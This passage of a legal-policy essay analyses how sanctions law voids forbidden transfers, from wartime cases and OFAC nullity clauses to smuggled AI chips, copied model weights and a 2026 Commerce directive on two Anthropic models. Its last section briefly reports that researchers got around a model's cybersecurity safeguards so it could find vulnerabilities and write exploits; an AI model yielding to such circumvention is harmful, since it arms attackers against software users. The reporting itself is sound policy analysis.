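Contracts made before the war raised a different problem because they were lawful when made. In *Ertel Bieber v. Rio Tinto* (1918), a British mining company had agreed to supply ore to German firms. The contracts suspended deliveries if war prevented them, and the German firms argued that the obligations would revive in peacetime. The House of Lords held the contracts void as contrary to public policy, and said it would have done so even if German law had allowed them. A treatise chapter, *Discharge Or Suspension By War Of Prior Contracts*, explains that suspending such a contract instead of ending it would strengthen the enemy's position at the end of the war. A German factory with a guaranteed supply of ore could use that guarantee to plan and borrow during the war.

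The Lords applied this reasoning in *Fried Krupp Aktiengesellschaft v Orconera Iron Ore Co Ltd* (1919). The German steelmaker Krupp had succeeded one of four ironmasters who founded a British ore company in 1873 and secured supplies from it for 99 years. War dissolved Krupp's supply contract with more than 50 years left to run.

### From enemies to frozen assets

Congress wrote the rule into the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917. An unlicensed transfer that broke the Act's ban on enemy trade conferred no right or remedy. The Act also created an Alien Property Custodian, an official who could take over enemy property in the United States. In 1933 Congress extended the President's financial powers under the Act to peacetime national emergencies, so that Franklin Roosevelt could close the banks during a panic.

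Roosevelt used these powers on 10 April 1940, the day after Germany invaded Norway and Denmark. Executive Order 8389 froze the two countries' assets in the United States so that the invaders could not force the owners to sign them over. On 14 June 1941 he extended the freeze to Germany, Italy and most of the rest of continental Europe, although the United States was still neutral. By 1942 the freeze covered more than $7 billion in assets.

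The foreign owner kept title, as under OFAC's blocking rules today. Title passed to the Custodian only when the government chose to "vest" the property. In April 1942 the Treasury issued General Ruling No. 12, which defined a forbidden "transfer" broadly enough to include the creation of a lien (a creditor's claim on a particular asset) and a court's seizure of a bank account.

After the attack on Pearl Harbor, Congress added express powers to "nullify" and "void" dealings in foreign property. In 1977 it copied those words into the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). OFAC can therefore void a transfer in peacetime, without proving that either party is an enemy.

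### The modern clause, part by part

Every set of OFAC regulations that blocks property contains a nullity clause with largely standard wording, according to *OFAC general note on the boilerplate provision*. The clause for current sanctions on Russia, section 587.202, has five main parts.

Paragraph (a) voids any transfer of blocked property made after the effective date in violation of the regulations. The Zimbabwe version, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Effect of transfers violating the provisions of this part*, adds that nobody may use such a transfer to claim any "right, remedy, power, or privilege" in the property. For a party that OFAC names on a list, the effective date is generally the date of actual or constructive notice of the blocking, whichever is earlier. Constructive notice means the law treats people as informed, for example because the government has published the listing,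 whether or not they read it.

Reselling blocked property does not unblock it. An older clause in the Code of Federal Regulations, on drug traffickers, expressly covers property in which a trafficker "has or has had an interest" since the effective date. If a trafficker sold a blocked building to a friend, who then sold it to a stranger, the stranger would gain no right to the building because the friend never received one.

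Paragraph (b) covers transfers before the effective date, which would otherwise be easy to invent. A blocked person might produce a contract, apparently signed a month before the listing, that gives shares to a brother. The brother can rely on it only if the broker holding the shares had written notice of the transfer, or had acknowledged it in writing, before the effective date. This requirement rules out claims based on a backdated contract the broker has never seen, but also an honest brother's claim if he did not tell the broker in time.

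Under paragraph (c), an OFAC licence issued before, during or after the transfer can make it as valid as it would have been without the sanctions. A licence issued afterwards must expressly cover the completed transfer. If the investor's $1 million purchase also involved a forged signature, the forgery would still invalidate the sale despite the licence.

This cure makes OFAC's "void" weaker than the word ordinarily implies. Grossmayer could not validate his cotton purchase by approving it later, but a government official can validate a modern transfer months after the parties made it. Until then, the parties cannot validate the transfer by agreement.

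Paragraph (d) protects an innocent holder, meaning a person "with whom" somebody else's property is or was held, such as a bank. Suppose a bank pays $50,000 out of a blocked account because a customer shows it a licence obtained by fraud. If the payment is void, the bank may still owe the account $50,000 and have to pay twice. To avoid this, the bank must satisfy OFAC on three points:

- The bank did not wilfully break the regulations.
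- It had no reasonable cause to know or suspect that the transfer lacked a valid licence, given all the facts known or available to it.
- It reported the full circumstances to OFAC promptly after discovering the problem.

Under a note to the North Korean version in the Code of Federal Regulations, filing the report does not prove the first two points. The rule protects only the holder. It would save the bank from paying twice, but the person who received the $50,000 could not use the bank's innocence to keep the money.

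Paragraph (e) voids court process against blocked property unless OFAC has licensed it. This includes attachments, which are court orders that reserve a debtor's property for a creditor. Without this paragraph, a blocked person could transfer assets through a court by having a friendly creditor sue and then losing the case on purpose. The terrorism version in the Code of Federal Regulations makes an exception where the law provides otherwise, which allows for the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. Under that act, victims with court judgments can collect from certain blocked assets of terrorist groups and their state sponsors.

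### Can a court transfer what the government has frozen?

The first big test concerned music royalties. The American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers (ASCAP) owed money to AKM, an Austrian association of composers. On 12 June 1941 a New York court appointed Propper as temporary receiver of AKM's local assets, to collect them for its creditors. Two days later Roosevelt extended his freeze to Austrian property. The court made Propper permanent receiver in September, and in 1943 the Alien Property Custodian vested AKM's claim in himself.

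The U.S. Supreme Court decided for the Custodian in *Propper v. Clark* (1949). It accepted the lower courts' view that a temporary receiver in New York gets only a right to possession. Title could have passed only in September, and by then the freeze prevented any transfer without a licence, even by court order. If Propper had become permanent receiver three days before the freeze, he would apparently have obtained the claim.

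The relevant ban covered transfers of credit between "banking institutions", so the Court had to treat both ASCAP and Propper as banking institutions to reach this result. Propper called that reading "utter fantasy", and Justice Jackson dissented over ASCAP. But the President's definition included anyone who held credits for others as an incidental part of business, and Congress had approved it. The Court admitted that the freeze inconvenienced people who had done nothing against the national interest, but refused to narrow the order for that reason.

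### Good against the debtor, useless against the government

Creditors of Germany's central bank, the Reichsbank, tried a more modest approach. On 11 December 1941, the day Germany declared war on the United States, a creditor named Zittman attached the accounts of the Reichsbank and another German bank at Chase National Bank in New York. A second creditor attached Reichsbank money at Chase six weeks later. Both won default judgments, but neither could collect without a federal licence. In October 1946 the Custodian vested the German banks' rights in the accounts. About 16 months later he asked the courts to declare that the creditors had acquired no interest in them.

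The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the government in *Zittman v. McGrath* (1951), holding that the attachments were valid against the German banks. Under New York law, an attachment only froze the account a second time, without transferring title or money, so it did not benefit the enemy. The government had also told New York's highest court in 1942 that such attachments were compatible with the freeze, and officials had consistently treated them as valid. According to the case's syllabus, the Custodian could not cancel the attachments by taking over only the German banks' own "right, title, and interest".

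In a companion case decided the same day, the U.S. Supreme Court let the Custodian take possession of other Reichsbank money that the same creditors had attached at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. In that case, he had ordered the Federal Reserve Bank to hand over the funds themselves and had not asked the Court to cancel the attachments. The Court left the creditors' priority to be decided later.

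Justice Reed objected that this left the Custodian in charge of money without knowing what he could do with it. He also repeated the Custodian's warning about speculators. If a later attachment could bind the government, the owner of a frozen account could sell its rights cheaply to a friendly buyer willing to wait until the freeze ended.

The U.S. Supreme Court settled the matter in *Orvis v. Brownell* (1953). American creditors of a Japanese business had attached money that the cotton merchant Anderson, Clayton & Co. owed the business. They had no licence for the attachment, and after they won their case, officials refused to license payment. The Court held that the attachment determined the creditors' position against their Japanese debtor but gave them no property right they could assert against the Custodian.

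That distinction mattered because the claims against the Japanese debtor far exceeded the money available. If creditors owed $4 million shared a $1 million fund in proportion to their claims, a creditor owed $400,000 would receive $100,000, whereas a property right would have secured the full amount. Justices Douglas and Frankfurter dissented, asking why the Court had protected the lien in *Zittman* if nobody could use it against the Custodian, who now held the money.

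The creditors' judgments still established how much the debtor owed. The modern clause leaves later creditors less room for argument than *Zittman* did, because paragraph (e) expressly voids unlicensed attachments of blocked property.

### Iranian money and a revocable licence

After Iranian militants took American diplomats hostage in November 1979, President Carter blocked the Iranian government's property. A general licence, which the Treasury could revoke at any time, allowed creditors to attach the property but not to obtain final judgments. Dames & Moore, an American engineering firm, claimed about $3.4 million for studying sites for an Iranian nuclear power plant, and attached the property of several Iranian banks.

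In January 1981 Iran released the hostages under an agreement that required the United States to cancel these attachments and send the claims to an international tribunal. Carter revoked the licences and nullified the interests that creditors had acquired since the blocking. He also ordered banks to transfer the assets to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and Dames & Moore sued.

The Supreme Court upheld the cancellation in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), eight days after it heard the case. It reasoned that frozen assets serve as a "bargaining chip" in negotiations, and that private creditors could deplete them if their attachments bound the President. The Court relied on IEEPA's power to "nullify" transfers and on its decisions in *Propper* and *Orvis*. IEEPA did not authorise the President to suspend the underlying claims, but the Court upheld that step because Congress had long accepted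 such settlements and the tribunal offered another way to seek payment.

Dames & Moore also argued that the government had taken its property without compensation. The U.S. Supreme Court answered in a footnote that an attachment under a revocable licence was never property of the kind the Constitution protects. Justice Powell did not join that footnote. He thought the government might have taken something of value by making the attachments revocable in the first place. The Court left open whether suspending the claims themselves might entitle the firm to compensation.

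### Land in Berlin

European law reached a similar result without declaring the contract void. In December 2000 two women agreed to sell land and buildings in Berlin to three buyers. In Germany the buyer of land becomes its owner only when officials enter the transfer in the land register. Before officials registered this transfer, one of the buyers appeared on the European Union's list of people associated with Osama bin Laden, al-Qaida or the Taliban. In December 2004 the Berlin registry refused to make the entry (Agence Europe, *According to Advocate General anti-terrorism measures prohibit transfer of ownership of property*, 2007).

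In *Möllendorf* (2007), the European Court of Justice agreed with the registry. EU law prohibited anyone from making economic resources available to listed people, and registration would have let the listed buyer mortgage or sell the land. It did not matter what the price was or that the sellers had lawfully made the contract years earlier. The other two buyers, who were not on the list, could not complete the purchase either.

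The sellers then faced a demand under German law to repay the price. The contract had not been void from the start, but completing the sale had since become unlawful. The Court left it to the German judges to decide whether repayment would interfere disproportionately with the sellers' right to property.

### When the order has worked

In the modern cases the asset was a record that somebody else kept, or depended on one. ASCAP owed a debt, Chase and the Federal Reserve held accounts, and the Berlin registry decided whose name went into its books. None of these institutions had anything to gain from defying the government, and each could stop the transfer by doing nothing. When claimants went to court to get the asset, the judges applied the freeze, so nobody had to search for the property or recover it.

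Enforcement against physical goods also depended on force. The cargo owners in the English cases lost their goods because warships stopped the vessels, and Grossmayer lost his cotton because an army captured Savannah. If the cotton had stayed hidden in a warehouse until the war ended, he might have sold it for cash without his void title ever coming before a court.

A freeze order also works only if the court hearing the dispute accepts it. In January 1986 President Reagan froze Libyan assets, including deposits at foreign branches of American banks. The Libyan Arab Foreign Bank sued Bankers Trust, an American bank, for dollars that Bankers Trust held, or should have held, at its London branch. The asset was a record kept by a bank willing to obey the freeze, but in 1987 the English High Court ordered Bankers Trust to pay about $292 million. English law governed the London account, and the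 American freeze did not excuse the bank from paying there.

Declaring transfers void has therefore worked best where the government could identify the asset and both its custodian and the local courts followed the order. A New York bank account meets these conditions much better than goods a buyer already holds abroad, and better than information a buyer can copy.

### What happens to innocent third parties?

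The main objection to voiding transfers is that the loss often falls on people who did not help anyone evade restrictions. Dames & Moore had done the work it wanted payment for. The creditors in *Orvis* had a valid debt, and the sellers in Berlin could not have known in 2000 whom the EU would later list. Justice Powell made the point in constitutional terms, quoting an earlier decision that the government should not force "some people alone to bear public burdens" that the whole public ought to share.

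Supporters of the rule can answer that any broad exception for innocent people would attract impostors. A blocked owner could sell to a relative, who could sell to a stranger, and officials would then have to prove what the stranger knew. The same difficulty explains why the wartime courts refused to listen to Escott, since any smuggler could claim to be bringing home old property. This is a strong reason to put the burden of proof on the person claiming the property, but a weaker reason to deny that person any chance to meet it.

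OFAC's clause answers part of the objection. A bank that made an honest mistake can avoid paying twice, and a person who received property before the listing can keep it if the written evidence is good enough. A licence can validate other transfers, including one to a buyer who did not know that the seller was blocked, and creditors can ask for a licence too.

But nobody has a right to a licence. The creditors in *Orvis* asked for one and officials refused, even though the debt was real. Officials may reasonably prefer to keep an asset frozen for use in negotiations, even if the applicant has behaved well. The applicant can challenge a refusal in court, but judges give OFAC wide discretion.

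The gap is widest for an honest buyer who has paid for blocked property. That buyer cannot keep the property simply by proving good faith, as the honest buyer of a car from the writer of a bad cheque can. A buyer who already has the goods might argue that it is a person with whom the property "is or was held", and so claim the protection of paragraph (d), but that wording fits a bank or warehouse that keeps property for somebody else much more naturally. Without a licence, the buyer's remaining option is to try to recover the price from the seller. If OFAC has blocked the seller, the refund also needs permission.

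## What voidness could do to chips, contracts and copied weights

Unlike OFAC's regulations, the EAR contain no clause that voids a forbidden sale. If a company on the Entity List buys a server without a licence, ordinary sales law decides who owns the machine. Congress could extend OFAC's nullity rule to advanced chips. That rule usually stops a blocked person from disposing of property, but in a chip sale the barred party is generally the buyer, so voiding the sale would make the seller the owner again.

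### One server, three resales

Suppose an American server maker sells a server with eight H100s for $250,000 to a Florida company that lies about who it is buying for. The company resells the server to a dealer in Taiwan for $300,000. That dealer sells it for $330,000 to a dealer in Malaysia, who sells it to the Singapore data-centre operator for $360,000. Neither the dealers nor the operator suspects anything.

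Under section 2-403 of the Uniform Commercial Code, the Florida company has a voidable title. The server maker can cancel the sale for fraud while the company still has the server, but not after an honest buyer has paid for it. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Power to transfer; good faith purchase of goods; "entrusting"* covers sales in which the seller was deceived about the buyer's identity, and even fraud punishable as larceny. The Taiwanese dealer therefore owns the server and can pass that ownership to later buyers, because a buyer acquires whatever title its seller had.

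The buyer has to be honest, but the test can be lenient. In *Midway Auto Sales, Inc. v. Clarkson*, an Arkansas case about a car bought with a bad cheque, the court defined good faith as "honesty in fact", according to LexPlug. Most states now also expect buyers to follow reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing, and a dealer that ignored BIS's red flags might not meet them.

If the first sale were void, the server maker would still own the server and could demand it from the Singapore operator. The operator would claim $360,000 back from the Malaysian dealer, who would claim $330,000 back from the Taiwanese dealer. The Taiwanese dealer would have a $300,000 claim against a Florida company that has probably closed. If that company couldn't pay but everyone else could, the Taiwanese dealer would lose $300,000.

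The best argument for a nullity rule is that the loss would fall on the dealer who dealt directly with the front company and had the best chance to check it. Buyers would start asking for proof that each server left the United States lawfully, and servers without that proof would sell for less. But the proof would have to be reliable. In one recent case, the accused allegedly used a hair dryer to move stickers from real Nvidia products onto dummy servers, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*.

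A nullity rule could also reward a server maker that had helped with the fraud. The maker would own the server again and keep the $250,000, unless the Florida company dared to ask for a refund. To prevent this, Congress would have to deny such a maker the server or give the server to the government. Courts in Taiwan, Malaysia and Singapore might ignore the rule, since courts usually apply the law of the place where goods were at the time of each sale to decide who owns them.

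### General Prohibition Ten

The nearest equivalent in the EAR is General Prohibition Ten. Under BIS's *Part 736*, anyone who knows that somebody has violated the rules in connection with an item may not buy, sell, finance, store, use, lend, transport, dispose of or otherwise service it. No licence exception applies. The version in the Export Control Reform Act, under the U.S. Code's *Penalties*, also forbids negotiating such a deal. The prohibition binds foreigners too, as BIS confirms in *Activities involving items that may have been illegally exported or reexported*, a section of the EAR about goods in Libya.

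General Prohibition Ten does not change who owns the item, but it bars the owner from doing nearly anything with it. Suppose the Singapore operator bought its server in March and learns in June that the Florida company exported it illegally. The operator still owns the server, but the prohibition, read literally, bars it from running, storing or scrapping the server without BIS's permission. Its use before June was lawful under this prohibition because it didn't know of the violation.

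*Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)*, which BIS issued in May 2025, applied the prohibition to a whole class of Chinese-designed chips. BIS names Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, and warns that the list is not complete. It reasoned that such chips were probably designed with American software or made with equipment derived from American technology, which would bring them under the EAR. In that case, sending the design files to the factory required a licence, and sending the finished chips back to the designer required another. The involvement of certain Entity List companies could also have required a licence. BIS therefore presumes that the chips come from a violation unless the licences exist.

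BIS tells anyone who wants to use these chips to first confirm with the supplier that both licences exist. Its one concession is a promise not to act against people who obtain a chip solely to analyse it, for example by destroying it in a test. Hughes Hubbard describe the guidance as BIS's first of its kind on General Prohibition Ten. According to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025), a company can rebut the presumption in theory but will find it hard in practice.

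A cloud company in Malaysia that also buys Nvidia chips has good reason to avoid Ascend chips after this notice. A Chinese company that runs them in China, and can't buy the best American chips anyway, has much less to lose. The notice is therefore likely to limit Huawei's exports more than its sales in China.

For smuggled Nvidia chips, the ban on servicing could matter more than the ban on use, because large clusters break down and need parts. An Nvidia spokesman said the company provides no support or repairs for restricted products (Maruccia, 2025, *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*). But US officials now think smugglers have brought more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia processors into China, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Engadget, so the lack of official repairs has evidently not deterred buyers.

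### Forfeiture

Forfeiture transfers ownership to the government. A person convicted of a wilful export violation forfeits any of their property that they used in the crime, gained from it, or exported or meant to export. Because the U.S. Code limits this forfeiture to the convicted person's property, it does not ordinarily apply to a server that an honest buyer already owns.

An older law, the U.S. Code's *Illegal exportation of war materials*, which dates from 1917, allows forfeiture without a conviction. It covers ordinary commodities and technology as well as weapons. Officials may seize goods that somebody is exporting or intends to export unlawfully, along with the ship, vehicle or aircraft that carries them. The Congressional Research Service's *Crime and Forfeiture* (2015) explains that in civil forfeiture the property is the defendant, and the owner's innocence makes no difference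 unless the statute says so. Congress created a general defence for innocent owners in 2000 but excluded the 1917 law from it. An honest owner whose servers pass through an American port could therefore lose them, and would have to ask the government to return them as a favour.

Under a broader statute, ownership passes to the United States at the moment of the offence, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §981*. This works like a backdated nullity rule, because a smuggler can't defeat the government's claim by selling to a friend. Buyers who paid and had no reason to suspect anything have a defence, so this statute is a better model for chips than the 1917 one.

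The government still has to seize the goods. In the Janford Realtor case, prosecutors are seeking forfeiture of 50 H200 chips that officials stopped before export. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), 400 A100 chips from the same alleged scheme had already reached China. In another investigation, officials seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash, but the smugglers had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*.

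### Contracts that a court will not enforce

A tenant cannot return computing power it has used, so disputes over an illegal rental are about money, such as unpaid rent or a deposit.

The leading American decision on sanctions, the Ninth Circuit's *Bassidji v. Goe* (2005), arose from a plan by an Iranian company and a Hong Kong company to harvest brine shrimp eggs from a lake in Iran. Simon Goe, an American, allegedly guaranteed up to $1,875,603 of the costs of an Iranian partner, Karim Arshian, and then refused to pay. Arshian, who was in prison, sold his claim to Massoud Bassidji, who lived in Toronto.

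The trade between Hong Kong and Iran was lawful, but US sanctions barred Americans from guaranteeing it. The Ninth Circuit held that it could not order Goe to do something the sanctions prohibited, however unfairly he had behaved. Arshian's sale of the claim to Bassidji made no difference, because Bassidji had only the rights Arshian had. The court distinguished this from cases where the payment itself would be legal, in which a court may consider who was more to blame and whether one side would get something for nothing.

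That distinction matters for rented chips. Suppose the Singapore operator supplied computing power without a licence and its Chinese tenant owes $2 million in rent. The November 2026 rule restricts what can be supplied to the tenant but does not forbid the tenant from paying, so an American court would have some room to weigh the fairness of the operator's claim. If OFAC had blocked the tenant, the payment itself would need a licence.

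Courts have used that discretion differently. The law firm Severson summarises a case in which a man agreed to sell another person's properties in Iran and hand over the proceeds. The contract broke the sanctions, but the court enforced it because the sales were complete and the seller was more at fault than the owner for not getting a licence. In *Shanehsaz v. Johnson* (Southern District of Indiana, 2017), a plaintiff who sought the proceeds of a forbidden investment in Iran got nothing because the court considered the remedy itself illegal.

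A barred buyer is in the weakest position if it knew the purchase was illegal. During the hostage crisis, an Iranian state company tried to buy embargoed American chemicals through a series of middlemen. It later sued for damages, but the Southern District of New York dismissed the claim in *National Petrochemical Co. v. M/T Stolt Sheaf* (1989) because the company had known the purchase was illegal. A Chinese company that hid behind the Malaysian tenant could expect similar treatment if it sued in New York for computing power it never received.

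English courts are more willing to return money. In the UK Supreme Court's *Patel v Mirza* (2016), Mr Patel had given Mr Mirza £620,000 to bet on a bank's shares using inside information. The information never came, and Mr Mirza kept the money. All nine judges held that Mr Patel could have it back. The majority asked whether refusing the claim would serve the purpose of the law he had broken, how it would affect other public policies, and whether it would be proportionate. They held that a person who would otherwise be entitled to a refund should not normally lose it just because the purpose of the payment was unlawful.

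A refund gives the buyer no chips, so it doesn't directly defeat an export control. But it lowers the financial risk of attempting evasion, since a barred buyer that prepays $5 million can hope to recover it if the plan fails. An English court would also have to decide how much weight to give a breach of American rather than British law.

Many commercial contracts send disputes to arbitration, which makes the result harder to predict. In 2011 the Ninth Circuit upheld an arbitration award to Iran against Cubic, an American defence company, over a 1977 contract. The court held that the policy of respecting foreign awards outweighed the policy against trade with Iran, according to Iran Times' *US court tells US firm it must pay its debt to Iran*. But the contract was lawful when the parties made it.

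### When the law only delays payment

Sanctions can also suspend an obligation without ending it. Irish companies had leased aircraft to two Russian airlines before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Letters of credit required the London branch of UniCredit, a German bank, to pay the lessors if they presented the right documents. Britain then banned payments connected with supplying aircraft to Russia. The lessors ended the leases and demanded payment, and the bank paid only after it obtained licences. The parties continued to dispute interest and legal costs.

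The English Court of Appeal held in 2024 that the ban had suspended the bank's duty to pay. The UK Supreme Court reached the same result in *UniCredit Bank v Celestial Aviation Services* (2026), so the lessors got no interest for the time the bank waited for licences. By then, the parties agreed that such a ban suspended the debt, and the court assumed this without deciding it. The court accepted that the ban could catch harmless payments, but considered licensing the right way to release them because a bank can't judge the wider public interest.

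Suspension works better for a debt than for a service. A lessor paid six months late loses six months' interest. If the Singapore operator has to switch off 300 chips for 90 days while BIS considers a licence, it loses 648,000 chip-hours, or about $1.3 million of rent at $2 an hour, and its tenant cannot recover the lost computing time. A contract for computing power therefore needs a clause on who bears that loss, because the general law may leave it with whichever party suffers it.

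### A ban on re-export inside the contract

Since March 2024, the European Union has required exporters of certain sensitive goods, including processors, to put a clause in their contracts that forbids re-export to Russia or for use there. Sales to a short list of partner countries, such as the United States and Japan, are exempt. The contract must give the exporter adequate remedies for a breach, and the exporter must tell its national authority when it learns of one. In its model clause, the European Commission suggests termination and a penalty set as a percentage of the price.

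If a dealer in Turkey breaks the clause, the exporter can sue for the penalty without proving that the dealer broke Turkish law, which may well allow the trade. The clause also gives an honest dealer clear notice of the restriction. But the exporter has a contract only with the dealer, so it usually can't sue the next buyer, and the dealer's resale to a Russian company remains valid unless some other law voids it.

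A similar clause for American chips could require the buyer to disclose later changes in tenants and could let the seller withdraw updates and support. That would fill a gap in the November 2026 rule, which does not require the buyer to promise anything.

### What lenders could lose

Nvidia calls its servers "financeable assets", meaning a new data-centre company can borrow against them. Suppose a bank lends the Singapore operator $50 million against its 2,000 chips, which cost $62.5 million at $250,000 per eight-chip server. The bank relies on the rent to repay the loan, and on the servers if the rent doesn't cover it.

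Export law can make it harder for the operator to repay its loan and for the bank to sell the servers securing it. If the operator loses a large tenant for lack of a licence, it has less income to meet the same loan payments. If the bank seizes the servers, it may need a BIS licence to sell them to another Singaporean company, since the November rule covers transfers within Singapore. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) warns lenders about both risks and advises them to secure rights to information when tenants or ownership change.

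That advice creates another problem for the bank, because General Prohibition Ten forbids anyone to "finance" an item once they know of a violation. A bank that discovers an illegal export may therefore have to stop lending. It is unclear from the wording whether a bank that leaves an old loan in place is financing the servers. The bank can't avoid the problem by refusing to investigate, because deliberate ignorance counts as knowledge.

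A nullity rule would hurt lenders more. The Uniform Commercial Code treats a lender that takes security over goods as a kind of purchaser, so an honest lender is protected if the borrower's title is only voidable. If the title were void, the lender would have no security. Lenders would then check where servers came from, as the rule's supporters would want, but would also charge honest data centres more or refuse to lend to them.

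### Why voiding a licence does not recall a copy

Unlike a buyer who returns a server, a licensee who returns a model's weights can keep a copy that nobody else knows about. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which somebody could copy over a 10-gigabit connection in under 15 minutes. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first Llama model, and within about a week somebody had posted them for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but others stayed in circulation.

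Voiding the licence could leave the developer worse off, because the same contract usually contains the duties to keep the weights secret, allow audits and delete the files when the licence ends. If the whole contract is void, the developer may not be able to enforce those duties. It would generally do better to terminate the licence for breach and keep the secrecy and deletion clauses in force.

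The developer can ask a court for an injunction ordering the licensee to stop using the weights and delete them. This works against a company with offices and bank accounts in a country whose courts will enforce the order, because those courts can punish disobedience, but it doesn't work against people nobody can identify.

Under American trade-secret law, a company that never signed a licence can still be liable if it acquires a secret when it knows, or has reason to know, that somebody obtained it improperly. In extraordinary cases a federal court can order officials to seize copies without warning the holder first. But the developer must have taken reasonable steps to keep the weights secret, and a court is unlikely to treat them as secret once they are freely available online.

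A model also needs chips to run on, so a cloud company that has been warned about an unlawful copy can make it harder to use by closing the account. The developer can withhold updates and technical help. BIS has ended its specific control on model weights, but if somebody breaks another export rule by sending weights to a barred company, General Prohibition Ten could forbid anyone who knows of the violation to host or service the copy. None of this stops a company that has its own chips and is content with the version it has.

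### Who loses the money, the chips and the model?

Suppose that in 2027 the Singapore operator buys another 40 servers for $10 million after giving the distributor a false list of tenants. A bank lends it $8 million, secured on the servers. The operator also obtains a licence to use the weights of a frontier model and, in breach of that licence, gives a copy to the Malaysian firm, which sends it to its client in Beijing. BIS then discovers that the list of tenants was false.

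| What is at stake | Under present American law | If the sale of the servers were void |
|---|---|---|
| The $10 million price | The distributor keeps it, unless it cancels the sale | The operator can ask for a refund, but a court may refuse because it lied |
| The 40 servers | The operator owns them but needs BIS's permission to use or sell them | The distributor owns them but needs a court in Singapore to get them back |
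| The bank's $8 million loan | The bank keeps its security but may need BIS's permission to sell the servers | The bank's security fails, though the operator still owes the debt |
| The copied model | The client in Beijing has it | The client in Beijing has it |

If the servers would now sell for $6 million and the operator has only $1 million in other assets, the honest bank could recover $7 million under present law once BIS allowed it to sell the servers. Under the nullity rule, the bank would recover $1 million, and the distributor would have a claim to servers worth $6 million, even though it had already been paid for them. The servers might keep running for the same tenants throughout, unless a Singaporean court intervened.

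The developer could cancel the operator's licence and sue both the operator and the Malaysian firm. To stop the client in Beijing from running the model, the developer would have to persuade a Chinese court to enforce an American company's trade secret against a Chinese company.

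## Controls on model weights and hosted models

The United States had a rule for 22 months that required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced AI models, but BIS never enforced it. The government's only serious attempt to keep foreigners away from a frontier model came in June 2026, when the Commerce Department wrote to a single developer about models the developer hosted itself. The developer then switched the models off for both foreign and American users.

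### The short life of ECCN 4E091

BIS gives each type of controlled item an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created ECCN 4E091 for the weights of closed models (those with unpublished weights) trained with more than 10^26 operations (Faegre Drinker, 2025). Training DeepSeek's V3 took an estimated 3.3 × 10^24 operations by the usual method, about a thirtieth of that threshold. A companion rule covered certain weights produced abroad with American technology. Companies based in the United States or a group of close allies could receive controlled weights under an exception, but BIS presumed that it would refuse most others.

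In its summary of the rule, BIS described the target as "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". The control did not apply to published weights, regardless of the computing power used to train them, or to closed models less powerful than the best open model. A developer that needed a licence to send its weights to a company in Singapore could therefore have published them online without one. BIS judged that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks at the time.

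The rule added a red flag for cloud providers whose customers were US subsidiaries of foreign companies, because such a subsidiary could train a model in the United States and then send the weights to its parent company abroad.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Two days earlier, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Under Secretary Kessler told his enforcement officials not to enforce it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. Formal repeal took much longer. BIS sent a replacement rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The remote access rule of 19 November 2026 deleted ECCN 4E091 and the companion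 rule on foreign-made weights, as Holland & Knight confirms.

BIS has no control written specifically for weights. Unpublished weights sent from the United States are probably still subject to the EAR, so a company on the Entity List would need a licence to receive them. An ordinary Chinese company generally would not, although it needs one to receive the chips the model runs on.

### The June 2026 directive

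Anthropic had two versions of its strongest model in June 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the public could use Fable 5, which had safeguards against certain cybersecurity tasks. Only selected organisations had access to Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of those safeguards lifted.

Within days of Fable 5's release, a US company told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. Without those safeguards, the model could find unknown software vulnerabilities and write working code to exploit them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed.

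On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an is-informed letter to Anthropic. It required the company to obtain a licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of the two models, including to any foreign person anywhere, even foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Commerce gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026).

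Anthropic said it could not block only foreign persons at such short notice, and it disabled both models for every customer. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. The company called the reported weakness narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

The shutdown also affected people who had never opened an Anthropic account, because many businesses build a model into their own products through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Greenberg Traurig advised these businesses to check for automatic routing and fallback settings that might still send a foreign employee's request to a restricted model.

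On 26 June Lutnick issued a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved Mythos 5 for some US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed restricted. Commerce ended the whole directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026). The policy consultant De Mooy (2026) says in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the shutdown lasted 19 days.

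### Is hosted access an export?

Commerce relied on two legal powers. Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that an item needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that it will reach military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

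Both powers concern exports, re-exports and transfers of items, but a hosted model stays on the developer's servers. Commerce nevertheless treated access through an API as a "release" of technology. The EAR recognise releases in which no file is transferred, as with deemed exports. If Mythos wrote exploit code for a user abroad, that code would cross a border, and the EAR already control some software and technology for breaking into computers. It also matters little for security whether a foreign intelligence service holds the weights or can query the model all day.

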